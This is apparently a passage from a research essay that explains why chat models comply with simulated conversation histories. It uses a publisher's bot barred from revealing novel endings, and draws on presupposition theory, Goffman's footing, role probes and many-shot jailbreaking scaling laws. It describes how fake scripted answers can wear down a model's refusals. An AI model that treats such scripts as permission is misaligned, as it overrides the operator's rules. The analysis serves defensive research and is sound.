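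Von Fintel also writes that listeners will do this when they have no opinion on the matter and trust the speaker to know, as with Phoebe and her cat, or when they don't care enough about it to interrupt. Neither condition applies to the publisher's bot. Its instructions already settle whether it may reveal endings, a reader is in no position to know better than the publisher, and the answer matters a great deal to the bot's task.

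Roberts adopts Thomason's account of accommodation as a way of removing obstacles. The listener works out what the speaker is trying to do, notices that some precondition is missing, and supplies it if possible. This may help explain why chat models are vulnerable, since their developers train them to work out what users want and help them get it. But Roberts requires that whatever the listener adds be consistent with what the parties already accept, and that the result be coherent.

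The bot ought to reject the presupposition, because it cannot consistently accept both that endings are secret and that it may reveal them here. However, the reader may never have seen the publisher's instructions. In that case, the ban is not common ground, and nothing the two share contradicts the presupposition. To accept the presupposition, the bot would still have to contradict its own information.

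So by the standards of von Fintel and Roberts, a careful listener in the bot's position would not accommodate the presupposition. The explanation works only if models accommodate presuppositions when they should not.

People do accept information that a question merely presupposes. Kissine and Pantazi review experiments in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues questioned participants about films of car accidents. In one experiment, some participants had to estimate how fast a car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and others "when it turned right". Later, 53 per cent of the first group remembered seeing a stop sign, compared with 35 per cent of the second. In another, 15 per cent of participants reported seeing an object that was not in the film when the question asked about "the" object, compared with 7 per cent when it asked about "a" one. Plausibility still matters.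 If a colleague in a European city blamed her lateness on a camel that wouldn't wake up, few people would accept it without question.

### How models handle false presuppositions

Two 2025 studies from Bielefeld University each tested whether GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B accept plainly false presuppositions. The presuppositions form a benchmark called FLEX.

The main FLEX study in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) used German questions about politicians who had supposedly been active at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the rival Christian Democrats' conference. He had given no such speech. The researchers combined 23 triggers with three sentence types (plain questions, negated ones and ones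 with a word like "possibly"), two levels of plausibility and eight pairings of parties to make 1,104 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times. Seven annotators then judged whether each reply rejected the false presupposition, accommodated it or was too imprecise to tell.

| Model | Rejected | Accommodated | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
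| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

(The text of the paper gives Llama's rejection rate as about 50 per cent, but the breakdown in its results table, which adds up to 100, has 15.6.)

Plausibility made the most consistent difference. GPT-4o accommodated the falsehood in 18.1 per cent of its replies when the supposed activity was normal for a conference, such as giving a speech, but in only 1.9 per cent when it was unlikely, such as karaoke. GPT-4o also rejected fewer falsehoods about parties that are politically close. The type of trigger had no such clear effect. The effect of plausibility suggests that a script could also make the presupposition easier to accept by making it seem more plausible that the bot gives away endings.

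The FLEX study cannot show whether a model that accepted a falsehood had the correct information. To test this, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) compared direct and loaded questions in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. They took 38 political claims from an official German voting-advice tool, to which each party had given its own answer. Direct questions asked whether it was true that a party supported, or did not support, a policy. Loaded questions presupposed the wrong answer. For instance, one asked whether voters had *discovered* that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, a policy the party did not support. There were 294 direct questions and 882 loaded ones, again with three replies to each.

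GPT-4o answered 76.5 per cent of the direct questions correctly. When asked loaded questions, it rejected the false presupposition in only 38.1 per cent of its replies and accommodated it in 41.4 per cent. Llama rejected the presupposition in 20.7 per cent of its replies and Mistral in 10.4 per cent.

The researchers asked two direct questions about each claim, three times each, so they could pick out the claims on which a model had been right all six times. GPT-4o did better on those claims, but it still rejected the falsehood in all three replies to only 53 per cent of the loaded questions. The publisher's bot could fail in a similar way, replying as though there were no ban even though its input contains one.

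Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people save face, avoiding contradiction that might embarrass the other person. GPT-4o answered 89.5 per cent of the direct questions correctly when the answer was yes, and 63.6 per cent when it was no. This pattern could reflect face-saving or just a habit of saying yes. The researchers also collected replies to loaded questions with true presuppositions but did not analyse them. Doing so might have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

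All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them are small. Newer models do better, but they still accept many false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article giving evidence for it. Letting the models reason before answering raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims.

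That range averages in the neutral questions, so part of it is ordinary error. At the most insistent level, the models failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent. The increase is hard to attribute to presupposition alone, because a demand for a supportive article also tests whether the model will argue a case on request.

These three studies are all about facts, such as whether a politician gave a speech. Nothing said in the chat can change such a fact, so a model that goes along with a false claim is wrong. But the right person can create a permission just by stating it, so a model has to keep track of who that person is. None of the studies gave a model a rule and then a request that presupposed an exception to it, and none included a simulated history. A model could be good at correcting false claims about politicians and still be poor at noticing that a reader has no power to lift a publisher's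 ban.

Researchers could easily apply the comparison between direct and loaded questions to permissions. They could show the bot the script and then, in separate runs, ask either whether it may reveal endings or what the next ending is. If it answered no to the first question but gave the ending in response to the second, it would be behaving as GPT-4o did with claims it could identify as false. If it answered yes to the first, the script would have changed how the bot describes its rules, which is closer to what Lewis meant by a boundary that moves.

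## Footing: who the model takes to be speaking

According to the footing explanation, the model treats the scripted answers as things it has said itself, and then continues as the same speaker. In the common-ground and presupposition explanations, the user puts those answers to the model and the model goes along with them.

A model has good reason to treat part of its input as its own words. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) compares the input to a theatre script, and in a genuine chat the lines under the assistant's tag are normally the model's own. The reader's message puts a second script inside the first, with a character who talks like the publisher's bot. According to the footing explanation, the model mistakes that character's lines for its own.

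### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker into three roles, which different people can fill. The *animator* speaks the words. The *author* chose the words and the sentiments in them. The *principal* is the one whose position the words express, and who has to stand by them. Goffman called the combination the *production format* of an utterance.

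A friend who tells you what she thinks of a film is all three, while a clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only the animator. Simultaneous interpreting is more complicated, because the interpreter may be voicing a speech that somebody else wrote for the person at the podium, who is committed to what it says.

A principal always acts in some capacity, so the same person can speak for different parties from one minute to the next. A committee member who "changes hats" might start speaking for the finance department, though she still chooses and voices her own words. A speaker's footing, or stance towards the words, also changes whenever they start reporting what someone else said.

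Goffman defines the animator as a body that moves its lips. *ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (Larsen, 2024), a Danish article that applies Goffman's three roles to ChatGPT, extends the term to someone who delivers a message in writing. Only this wider definition covers a script in a chat window.

### Quoting someone who is in the room

Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* analyses a recording of a woman called Ann telling a story at the table. When she and her husband, Don, visited friends in their new house, Don asked whether they had been able to pick the wallpaper or had been forced to accept it. When Ann repeats the question, she is its animator, and Don is its author and principal. She also laughs while saying his words, even partway through "wallpaper". The laughter is her comment on his question, so quotation marks could not separate his contribution from hers.

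Goodwin uses Don, who is sitting next to Ann as she tells the story, to criticise Goffman, who analysed the speaker in detail but only sorted hearers into types. On the video, Don turns back to the story and covers his mouth just before Ann quotes him, then smiles and moves his head in time with her laughter. When she breaks off to describe the house's price and location, he looks away at someone ladling soup. Later he defends himself by saying, "But I said it so innocuously".

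The publisher's bot is in a position like Don's, since somebody else is attributing words to it. But Don really had asked about the wallpaper, so he could dispute Ann's version, while the bot has nothing to compare the script with.

People also change footing to bring up things they would rather not say themselves. *Footing* (Gill, 2023) describes a 59-year-old patient who had received blood transfusions in the 1980s. She told her doctor, smiling, that her children kept asking whether she had ever had an AIDS test. This made her children the principals, the people whose worry the question expressed. The patient could raise the subject of a test without appearing to ask for one, which might have been awkward for someone in a low-risk group. The reader's script allows a similar evasion, because a character in it gives endings away and the reader never claims that the bot may do so.

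Later writers disagreed about how far to divide the roles. Levinson (1988), in *Putting linguistics on a proper footing*, expanded Goffman's list considerably and suggested basing the roles on a comparison of speech activities and grammar across languages. The anthropologist William Hanks objected to adding categories without end and argued that a few general practices could produce the whole variety, above all embedding, in which one arrangement of speakers and hearers sits inside another, as in any quotation. Goffman also used "footing" for much that researchers now study separately, such as stance and affiliation. Explaining the script requires only embedding and the division of the speaker into roles.

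### Whose words the script contains

| Utterance | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann repeats Don's question | Ann | Don | Don |
| The bot declines to name the murderer | The bot | The bot | The publisher, whose policy the reply expresses |
| The script shows the bot giving away an ending | The reader | The reader | Nobody, although the script presents the bot as principal |

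The last row differs from an ordinary quotation like Ann's because the reader wrote the bot's words instead of borrowing them. Goffman mentions a closer parallel, in which parents speak for a baby, using "I" and a lisping voice, and make it plain that they are talking for the child and not to it. Everyone understands that the baby has not expressed a view. If the child could later read a transcript that didn't note the speaker or the voice, some of those lines might look like its own.

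The word "I" makes such confusion easy. Goffman points out that in "She said, 'I insist you shut the window'", the "I" refers to a figure in the story, not the person talking. Likewise, if the bot in the script says "I can tell you how that one ends", the "I" refers to a character. The pronoun doesn't show whether that character is the bot about to reply, so the model has to infer this from the rest of the message.

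To test whether footing or common ground explains the effect, the reader could replace the dialogue with a summary stating that the bot had earlier told several endings. The summary would contain the same alleged agreement but no lines in the bot's voice. It should weaken refusals nearly as much as the dialogue if the effect comes from apparent agreement, but much less if it comes from the model taking the lines as its own.

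### How listeners recognise a quotation

In *Figure Composition*, Zuckerman distinguishes what a quotation consists of from how easily people can recognise it as one, which he calls transparency. Transparency depends on several kinds of cue. Speakers can announce a quotation with "she said", or set it off with a pause or a change of pitch, and writers can use quotation marks. Listeners can also follow dialogue that nobody introduces, because they notice shifts in vocabulary or accent and can infer from the pattern of question and answer that a new voice has come in.

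By these standards, the reader's script is quite transparent. It names its speakers and alternates their lines like a play, so a person would see immediately that one author had written both parts. The footing explanation therefore holds only if the model gives these cues less weight than it should.

Style may even mislead the model about who is speaking. People treat style as a sign of whether the speaker has changed. If the scripted answers read like the model's own, their style suggests that the model wrote them, although they came from the user.

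The explanation leads to a testable prediction. Let *a* be the chance that the model treats the scripted answers as its own. Let *p*₁ be its chance of giving away the new ending if it does, and *p*₀ its chance if it does not. Then

P(gives the ending) = *a* · *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *p*₀.

Clear marking of the dialogue as a quotation should lower *a* to some smaller value *a*′. The chance that the bot gives the ending then falls by

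(*a* − *a*′)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose the model treats the lines as its own 90 per cent of the time when they are unmarked and 30 per cent of the time when they are marked. Suppose also that it gives the ending 50 per cent of the time when it treats the lines as its own and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Marking the lines would then cut the overall rate at which it gives the ending from 47 to 29 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent includes any influence the script has for other reasons, since the model can still imitate the answers in it.

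If marking made no difference, there would be two possible reasons. The mark might have failed to change whose words the model took them to be, or the model might have been just as likely to give the ending either way. Only the second would count against the footing explanation, so an experiment has to measure *a* as well as the replies. It would also need a control, such as a neutral note of the same length, because a label on the dialogue might make the model more cautious for reasons unrelated to authorship. (Whether marking the source of a text works as a remedy is a separate, practical question.)

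### A designed ranking of speakers

Developers also care who is speaking, and they train many models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*. This is a ranking of the roles in a chat that determines which instructions the model should follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024, and OpenAI's rules on authority are one such ranking. In the general scheme, as Ye and colleagues describe it, system instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use text from a tool as information but never follow it as an instruction.

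The ranking relies on role tags, which make fewer distinctions than Goffman's scheme. A tag can show that a message came from the user, but not whether the user is quoting somebody or writing lines for an invented speaker.

A model that mistakes the scripted answers for its own may continue them, whether or not it treats them as permission. Ye and colleagues describe the assistant tag as marking text that the model should trust and continue because the model produced it. The mistake would not give the scripted answers more authority, since OpenAI's rules give none to them or to the assistant's own answers.

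Ye and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which researchers moved instructions from one role to another and often found the model's output unchanged. Either the model didn't recognize whose instruction it was reading, or it did and ignored the ranking of roles. The footing explanation depends on the first possibility, but the model's replies alone don't show which one occurred.

### Measuring the role a model registers

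To investigate the first possibility, Ye and colleagues trained *role probes*, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from a model's activations. The five roles were system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning.

The researchers trained the classifier on 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, that had nothing to do with chat. In ordinary conversations, user messages sound like users and carry user tags, so a classifier could learn to recognise the style and still appear to have learned the tag. To prevent this, the researchers put every passage under each of the five tags in turn, which gave about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens per model. Because the words were identical under every tag, the classifier could distinguish the roles only by the tag's effect on the activations. The researchers also left out the activations of the tags themselves and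 added random filler so that the classifier could not use position to identify the role.

For a token with activation **h**, a classifier of this type computes

P(role *r* | **h**) = exp(**w***ᵣ* · **h** + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(**w***ₛ* · **h** + *b*ₛ),

where **w***ᵣ* is a direction in the space of activations that training associates with role *r*, *b*ᵣ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the roles. The scores for the different roles therefore add up to one.

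The researchers then tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probes had not been trained on any conversations. The researchers tested three versions of the conversation, one with the correct tags, one with no tags, and one with all the text under a single user tag. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

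| Text in the style of | Correct tags | No tags | All under the user tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

(The paper's appendix gives 82 per cent, not 83, for reasoning without tags.)

The bottom row is the most relevant because it shows assistant-like text under a user tag, which is also what a simulated history contains. That text still scored 92 per cent as assistant text and only 1 per cent as user text.

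The researchers repeated the test from the tomato chat with 200 conversations and four models, this time putting all the text under a tool tag. User-style text still scored 76 to 88 per cent as the user's, compared with 84 to almost 100 per cent under the correct tags. Assistant-style text scored 85 to 98 per cent as the assistant's, compared with 93 to 100 per cent. The assistant-style score fell most in gpt-oss-20b, from 97 to 85 per cent, and barely changed in Nemotron-3-Nano.

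For these tests, the researchers replaced the original assistant replies with ones each model wrote itself. The text under the wrong tag was therefore in the model's own style, so the tests separate the effect of the tag from the effect of style, but they may overstate the effect of a script. A reader's imitation of the publisher's bot could score much lower. The test conversations also lacked the speaker names and surrounding remarks that a script might include, which could help a model detect that one person wrote both parts.

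By contrast, the score for the system role in gpt-oss-20b depended mainly on position. Untagged text near the start of the input scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt inserted at the hundredth token scored about 5 per cent. This should help the publisher's ban, which comes first, though the later parts of a long set of instructions might lose some of that advantage. The researchers did not test whether other models also rely on position.

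They also gave the model 160 pairs of conflicting instructions, each with one from the system and one from the user, and used the ratio of system to user scores to predict which it would follow. This prediction scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting from the length of the text scored 0.59.

### What the probes leave open

A score of 92 per cent for the assistant role does not quite show that the model takes the text to be its own, because the probe scores text only against fixed roles, and none of them means "a user writing lines for an assistant". The scores must add up to one, so embedded speech has to count as one or another of these roles. A model could represent the tomato advice as assistant-like along the direction the probe measures and still represent, along another direction, that the user supplied it. Ye and colleagues qualify their claim that tag and style share an internal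 feature by describing the match as one between overlapping projections.

The probe also does not distinguish the author from the principal, in Goffman's terms. Text can sound like the assistant without expressing a position the assistant holds, as a good parody does.

However, safety failures became more frequent as the scores rose, that is, as a model more strongly registered text as belonging to a role the text only resembled. The scores are therefore harder to dismiss as a measure of style alone. This does not establish that the same process occurs in simulated histories, where the text resembles the assistant's earlier turns.

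All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to larger ones. The probes are also linear. They detect each role along a single direction, so they could miss a distinction that a model stores in a more complicated way.

Both earlier explanations had difficulty accounting for why longer scripts have more effect. Ye and colleagues offer a hypothesis for later work that could help explain this, which is that confusion about roles builds up as a model reads more text in another role's style. A tenth scripted answer that repeats the ninth would then still have an effect, because it would make the model a little more likely to treat the whole series as its own. If the hypothesis is right, the assistant score of the scripted lines should rise through the script, and the effect on the reply should level off once the score does.

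### Asking the model who wrote a message

More directly, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) had models read a message and choose whether its author was "you" (the model), the user or the system. The order of the options varied so that a preference for one letter would not determine the result. A model passed if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for either the user's or the system's. Only seven of 25 models met this lenient standard.

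*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) concludes, more favourably, that chat-trained models do recognise their own output and react to it. In one of its tests, the instructions told the model that there was an even chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model then had to finish answering, check the reply for sudden changes of style or phrasing it would not have chosen, and judge whether they had. The publisher's bot isn't told what to look for, so even if it can spot a stranger's lines, it might not do so in ordinary use.

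Results of this kind are easy to misread, because a model that claims to have written everything will be right about all its own lines. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by averaging two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P("me" | the model wrote it) + P("not me" | someone else wrote it)].

A model that always answers "me" scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Researchers could apply the measure to the publisher's bot by mixing its own answers about novels with a reader's imitations and asking it which ones it wrote. They could then check whether the imitations it labels as its own are also the ones that most affect its next reply.

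A model could correctly deny having written the script and still continue it when asked for an ending. This could happen because a question about who wrote the script draws attention to authorship, which the request for an ending does not mention.

### From past words to the next reply

Even a model that takes the scripted answers as its own doesn't have to give another, just as people sometimes decline to repeat things they have said. Goffman notes that someone telling a story about their distant past may feel linked to the "I" in it only by biographical continuity, which they can emphasize or play down. Don, for example, admitted that he had asked about the wallpaper but then played it down.

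The footing explanation therefore needs a second claim, that a model's own earlier words influence what it does next. This is plausible for matters like tone, since a model that has been writing in short bullet points will probably continue to do so. The evidence is weaker for refusals. In the BLINDSPOT benchmark, some models often carried out requests they had themselves refused earlier in the same task. If a model's real refusals influence it so little, then taking some invented answers as its own would explain little, unless past compliance influences it more than past refusal does.

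## In-context learning: past replies as evidence about how to reply

The footing explanation works only if the model takes the scripted answers for its own, but in-context learning can work even if it doesn't. Each question-and-answer pair in the script is a *shot*, an example exchange that comes before the request, and language models tend to continue a series of examples regardless of who wrote them.

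Developers used this tendency before they had chat models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how, in 2021, Askell and colleagues took a model that had only learned to continue documents and put fourteen example conversations in its input, each with an assistant that behaved helpfully. This made the model a rudimentary assistant. Example dialogues might therefore also turn an existing assistant into a different kind of assistant.

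### What a reply reveals about the speaker

According to Marks and colleagues, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the reply in it, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This accounts for some strange results. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have.

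A reply can also be weaker evidence of the speaker's character if something else explains it, such as an explicit request. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can become hostile in unrelated conversations, but this does not happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code.

These examples concern training, which changes the model's weights. The in-context explanation applies the same reasoning to text in the input. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) tested this explanation by giving models a list of nonsensical, innocuous questions with yes-or-no answers. The questions were the same for every persona, and only the answers differed. The models still inferred something about the persona behind the answers, and this affected how they responded to later questions about safety. They could not have copied those responses from the examples,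 which had nothing to do with safety.

This view also avoids an objection to the common-ground explanation, that an invented transcript is no evidence of what the publisher's bot has done or may do. But it is good evidence of how the transcript itself will continue. A playwright who has written five lines in which a bot gives away endings will probably write a sixth. During its first stage of training, a model does little except predict such continuations, and whether the events took place makes no difference to the prediction. The model goes wrong when it treats its own reply to the reader as the next line of the transcript.

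### The many-shot power law

A longer series of examples should have more influence. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Anthropic, measured how much more. The researchers gave models simulated histories with up to hundreds of examples and recorded how likely the models were to then behave like the assistant in those examples.

They reported the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0 when the model is certain to give the reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives 4.6. This scale shows changes in behaviour that is still too rare to turn up when researchers sample a few replies. On every task, the average followed a power law:

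average of −log P = *C* · *n*^(−*k*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of shots, *C* sets the height of the curve, *k* sets how steeply it falls, and *K* is a floor the curve approaches but never reaches. Suppose *C* is 4, *k* is 0.5 and *K* is zero. The value is 2 at four shots, 1 at sixteen and 0.5 at sixty-four, which correspond to probabilities of about 14, 37 and 61 per cent. Each fourfold increase in shots halves the value, so each further gain takes many more shots than the last.

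Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form with harmless examples from tests of trivia, common sense and logic. They took this as some evidence that long simulated histories work through ordinary in-context learning. The inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because different processes can produce power laws. The researchers found two distinct mechanisms that did so in a simplified model of *induction heads*, which are components that continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier in the text.

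They also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability, and on many tasks they had a larger *k*. If the same ability is behind both results, a model that is better at learning a harmless task from examples will also more quickly pick up behaviour that its developers tried to train out of it.

The models in the study, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, are now old. The power law describes the effect but doesn't explain why examples influence a reply at all, or why some behaviours need more examples than others.

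### Weighing kinds of speaker

A common answer is that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with some confidence in each of several hypotheses and revises it as evidence comes in. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) worked out the curve this would produce in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*. The hypotheses in their paper are tasks the model might be facing, but for the publisher's bot they can be kinds of speaker.

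Let *ρ*ₘ be the model's initial confidence that it is dealing with speaker *m*, and *p*ₘ the probability that this speaker would produce an example like those in the script. After *n* such examples, the probability of another is

P(next | *n* examples) = Σₘ *ρ*ₘ · *p*ₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ *ρ*ₘ · *p*ₘⁿ.

This is an average over the speakers, and each example shifts weight towards the speakers who were more likely to have produced it.

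Take two speakers. A discreet bot gives away an ending 10 per cent of the time, and an indiscreet one 95 per cent of the time. The model starts out 99 per cent confident that the bot is discreet. The formula gives the following chances that the next reply reveals an ending:

| Endings already revealed in the script | Chance that the next reply reveals one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 51% |
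| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 94% |

The first example makes little difference because the model initially assigns one speaker a much higher probability. Two examples make the speakers about equally likely, and a few more make the other speaker far more likely.

Arora and colleagues tested their formula on small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five sources in equal amounts, so the correct initial confidence was the same for each source, and the values they recovered from the models' behaviour were roughly equal. They then fitted the formula to the first tenth of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The best of its three versions had an average error of 0.047, compared with 0.066 for the power law, but another version had an error of 0.156.

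On seven real chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula fit about as well as the alternatives, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The good fit therefore doesn't establish that these models reason in a Bayesian way, but the formula's parameters can be interpreted. When the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as a chat model, the trained version gave unsafe kinds of behaviour a lower initial probability. With enough examples, that probability still rose to its maximum, because the training had not removed the model's ability to imitate an unsafe speaker.

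### The belief model

In the example with two speakers, two or three revealed endings were enough. The models that Anil and colleagues studied often needed dozens of examples, so each example must count for less than it would under a simple application of Bayes' theorem. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this reduced weight into a model with only two hypotheses, that the speaker has some trait or lacks it.

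The model uses odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The *prior odds* are how likely the model is to behave in a given way, relative to not doing so, before it has read any examples. Bayes' theorem multiplies these odds by a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis explains the examples than the other does. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

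log odds after the examples = log prior odds + log [P(examples | trait) / P(examples | no trait)].

If every example fits the trait equally well, each adds the same amount, and the last term grows in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. To match the slower learning of real models, Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples. In effect, the *n*th example adds *A* · *n*^(−*a*), where *a* lies between 0 and 1. The total is then approximately

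*A* · (1 + 2^(−*a*) + 3^(−*a*) + … + *N*^(−*a*)) ≈ [*A* / (1 − *a*)] · *N*^(1−*a*).

Writing *b* for the log prior odds and *g* for *A* / (1 − *a*) gives

log odds = *b* + *g* · *N*^(1−*a*).

The probability of the behaviour is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). It passes one half when the log odds are zero, which happens at

*N** = (−*b* / *g*)^(1/(1−*a*)).

The exponent *a* is easy to confuse with the *k* of the power law. A model with a larger *k* learns faster, whereas a larger *a* makes later examples count for less, so evidence builds up more slowly.

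The discount comes from the data, not from Bayes' theorem, and a perfect reasoner would not apply it to independent examples. Because *a* is below 1, the total keeps growing as examples accumulate and eventually overcomes any prior, however low. If *a* were above 1, the total would approach a finite limit, and no script, however long, could overcome a low enough prior. A reasoner who noticed that one person had written the whole script should respond more like this.

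### An invented case

Suppose the publisher's bot has *b* = −6, *g* = 1 and *a* = 0.5. Its odds of revealing an ending start at about 1 to 400, and *N* examples add √*N* to the log odds. The last column shows the same bot with a lower prior.

| Examples | Log odds (*b* = −6) | Probability (*b* = −6) | Probability (*b* = −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
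| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The earliest examples provide the strongest evidence, but the probability rises fastest around the middle of the series. The first example adds a full unit to the log odds but raises the probability by less than half a percentage point. The 36th adds less than a tenth of a unit but raises the probability by about two points, because a given change in log odds changes the probability most when the two outcomes are about equally likely.

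Lowering *b* from −6 to −8 makes the bot about seven times less likely to reveal an ending when there is no script, and moves the crossing point from 36 examples to 64. On this account, a bot that almost always refuses a single question can still comply after a longer script.

The publisher could test whether its ban works like a prior by running scripts of several lengths, with and without the ban in the instructions. If the ban only changes *b*, the two sets of results should fit curves with the same *g* and *a*, but one curve should start lower. If the ban also makes the model give less weight to each scripted answer, *g* should fall too.

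The belief model and the power law cannot both be exactly right. In the invented case, going from 9 examples to 36 divides the negative log-probability by about 4, and going from 36 to 144 divides it by about 280. A power law without a floor would divide it by the same number both times, because each step quadruples the number of examples. Averaging over many questions with different crossing points hides some of this disagreement, because the average falls more gradually than the curve for any one question.

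### Testing the belief model

Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They asked whether it would say a given statement, such as one expressing a ruthless attitude, and measured the probability of "Yes" and "No". They used 1,000 questions for each of five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" fitted the trait for half of the questions, so the model could not succeed by always agreeing. They varied the number of in-context examples from 0 to 128.

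The researchers also varied something other than the text. *Activation steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, which is how Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests. Bigelow and colleagues computed a direction for each trait and added it at 29 strengths, some of them negative. If steering changes the model's starting point and examples supply evidence, the two should add up:

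log odds = *b* + *g* · *N*^(1−*a*) + *c* · *m*,

where *m* is the strength of the steering and *c* is how much each unit of it matters. Steering towards a trait should then move the whole learning curve to the left, so that the model needs fewer examples, and steering away from it should move the curve to the right.

For each trait, the researchers averaged the model's answers over 100 random sequences of examples at every combination of length and strength. This gave 725 values, to which they fitted the four numbers *b*, *g*, *a* and *c*. They left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted their results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the trait became more likely than not.

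The prediction of the crossing point is the more impressive result, because many of the 725 values lie on a plateau near 1, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. The test shows that steering and examples combine as the formula predicts, at least over a moderate range. But each fit used data from every script length at the other steering strengths, so the test does not show that anyone could forecast the effect of a much longer script from a few short ones.

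The results held up fairly well for other models and tasks. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the overall correlations were 0.98 and 0.97, and those for the crossing point were 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also worked on a task unrelated to personality, learning a scrambled set of labels for financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. It did less well on traits the model was inclined to show from the start, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

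The formula does not account for some limits of steering. At high strengths, the model's answers drifted towards chance even after many examples, and in some models, including phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Treating steering as a change of prior is therefore justified only for the models and strengths for which it works.

### One step or many

In the belief model's terms, Lewis's rule of accommodation predicts that the log odds will jump at the first scripted answer and stay level when later answers repeat it.

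Experiments on personas can help compare the two predictions. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical questions and first-person answers that fitted one figure, such as Charles Darwin or Marie Curie, without naming anyone. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. The table shows how often it answered as that figure, averaged over 15 personas.

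| Biographical answers in the input | Replies given as the figure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 32 | 50% |

The slow start is weaker evidence against accommodation than it looks. In the invented case with the bot, the first example had the largest effect on the log odds but almost none on the probability, so a single accommodation of the same size would have been just as hard to see. The later rise is better evidence against accommodation, because if the first answer had produced the whole effect, the sixth, tenth and twentieth would have added nothing.

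The scripted answers did not work like a declaration, but an explicit instruction had a different effect. When the system prompt told the model which figure it was, the model answered as that figure every time. This resembles Lewis's master, who can change what is permissible just by saying so. A Bayesian account explains the result equally well, since a direct instruction from the developer is overwhelming evidence about which character to play.

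Some curves rise quickly from the start. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim, Ududec and Requeima (2026) gave models examples that fitted the Terminator, who is a killer in one film and a protector in the next. Given details from the first film, GPT-4.1 took on the killer's identity in about 44 per cent of its replies after one example, and the rate levelled off at between 70 and 79 per cent. This is close to what accommodation predicts, but the belief model can also fit it, with a higher prior or stronger evidence from each example. Because the belief model can produce both sudden and gradual curves, it is hard to refute by the shape of a curve alone, which is why the steering experiments matter.

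A more serious difficulty is that averaging can make sudden changes look gradual. If the bot in each of 100 conversations switched completely to accommodating at a single scripted answer, but at a different one each time (the tenth in one conversation, the fortieth in another), the average would still rise smoothly.

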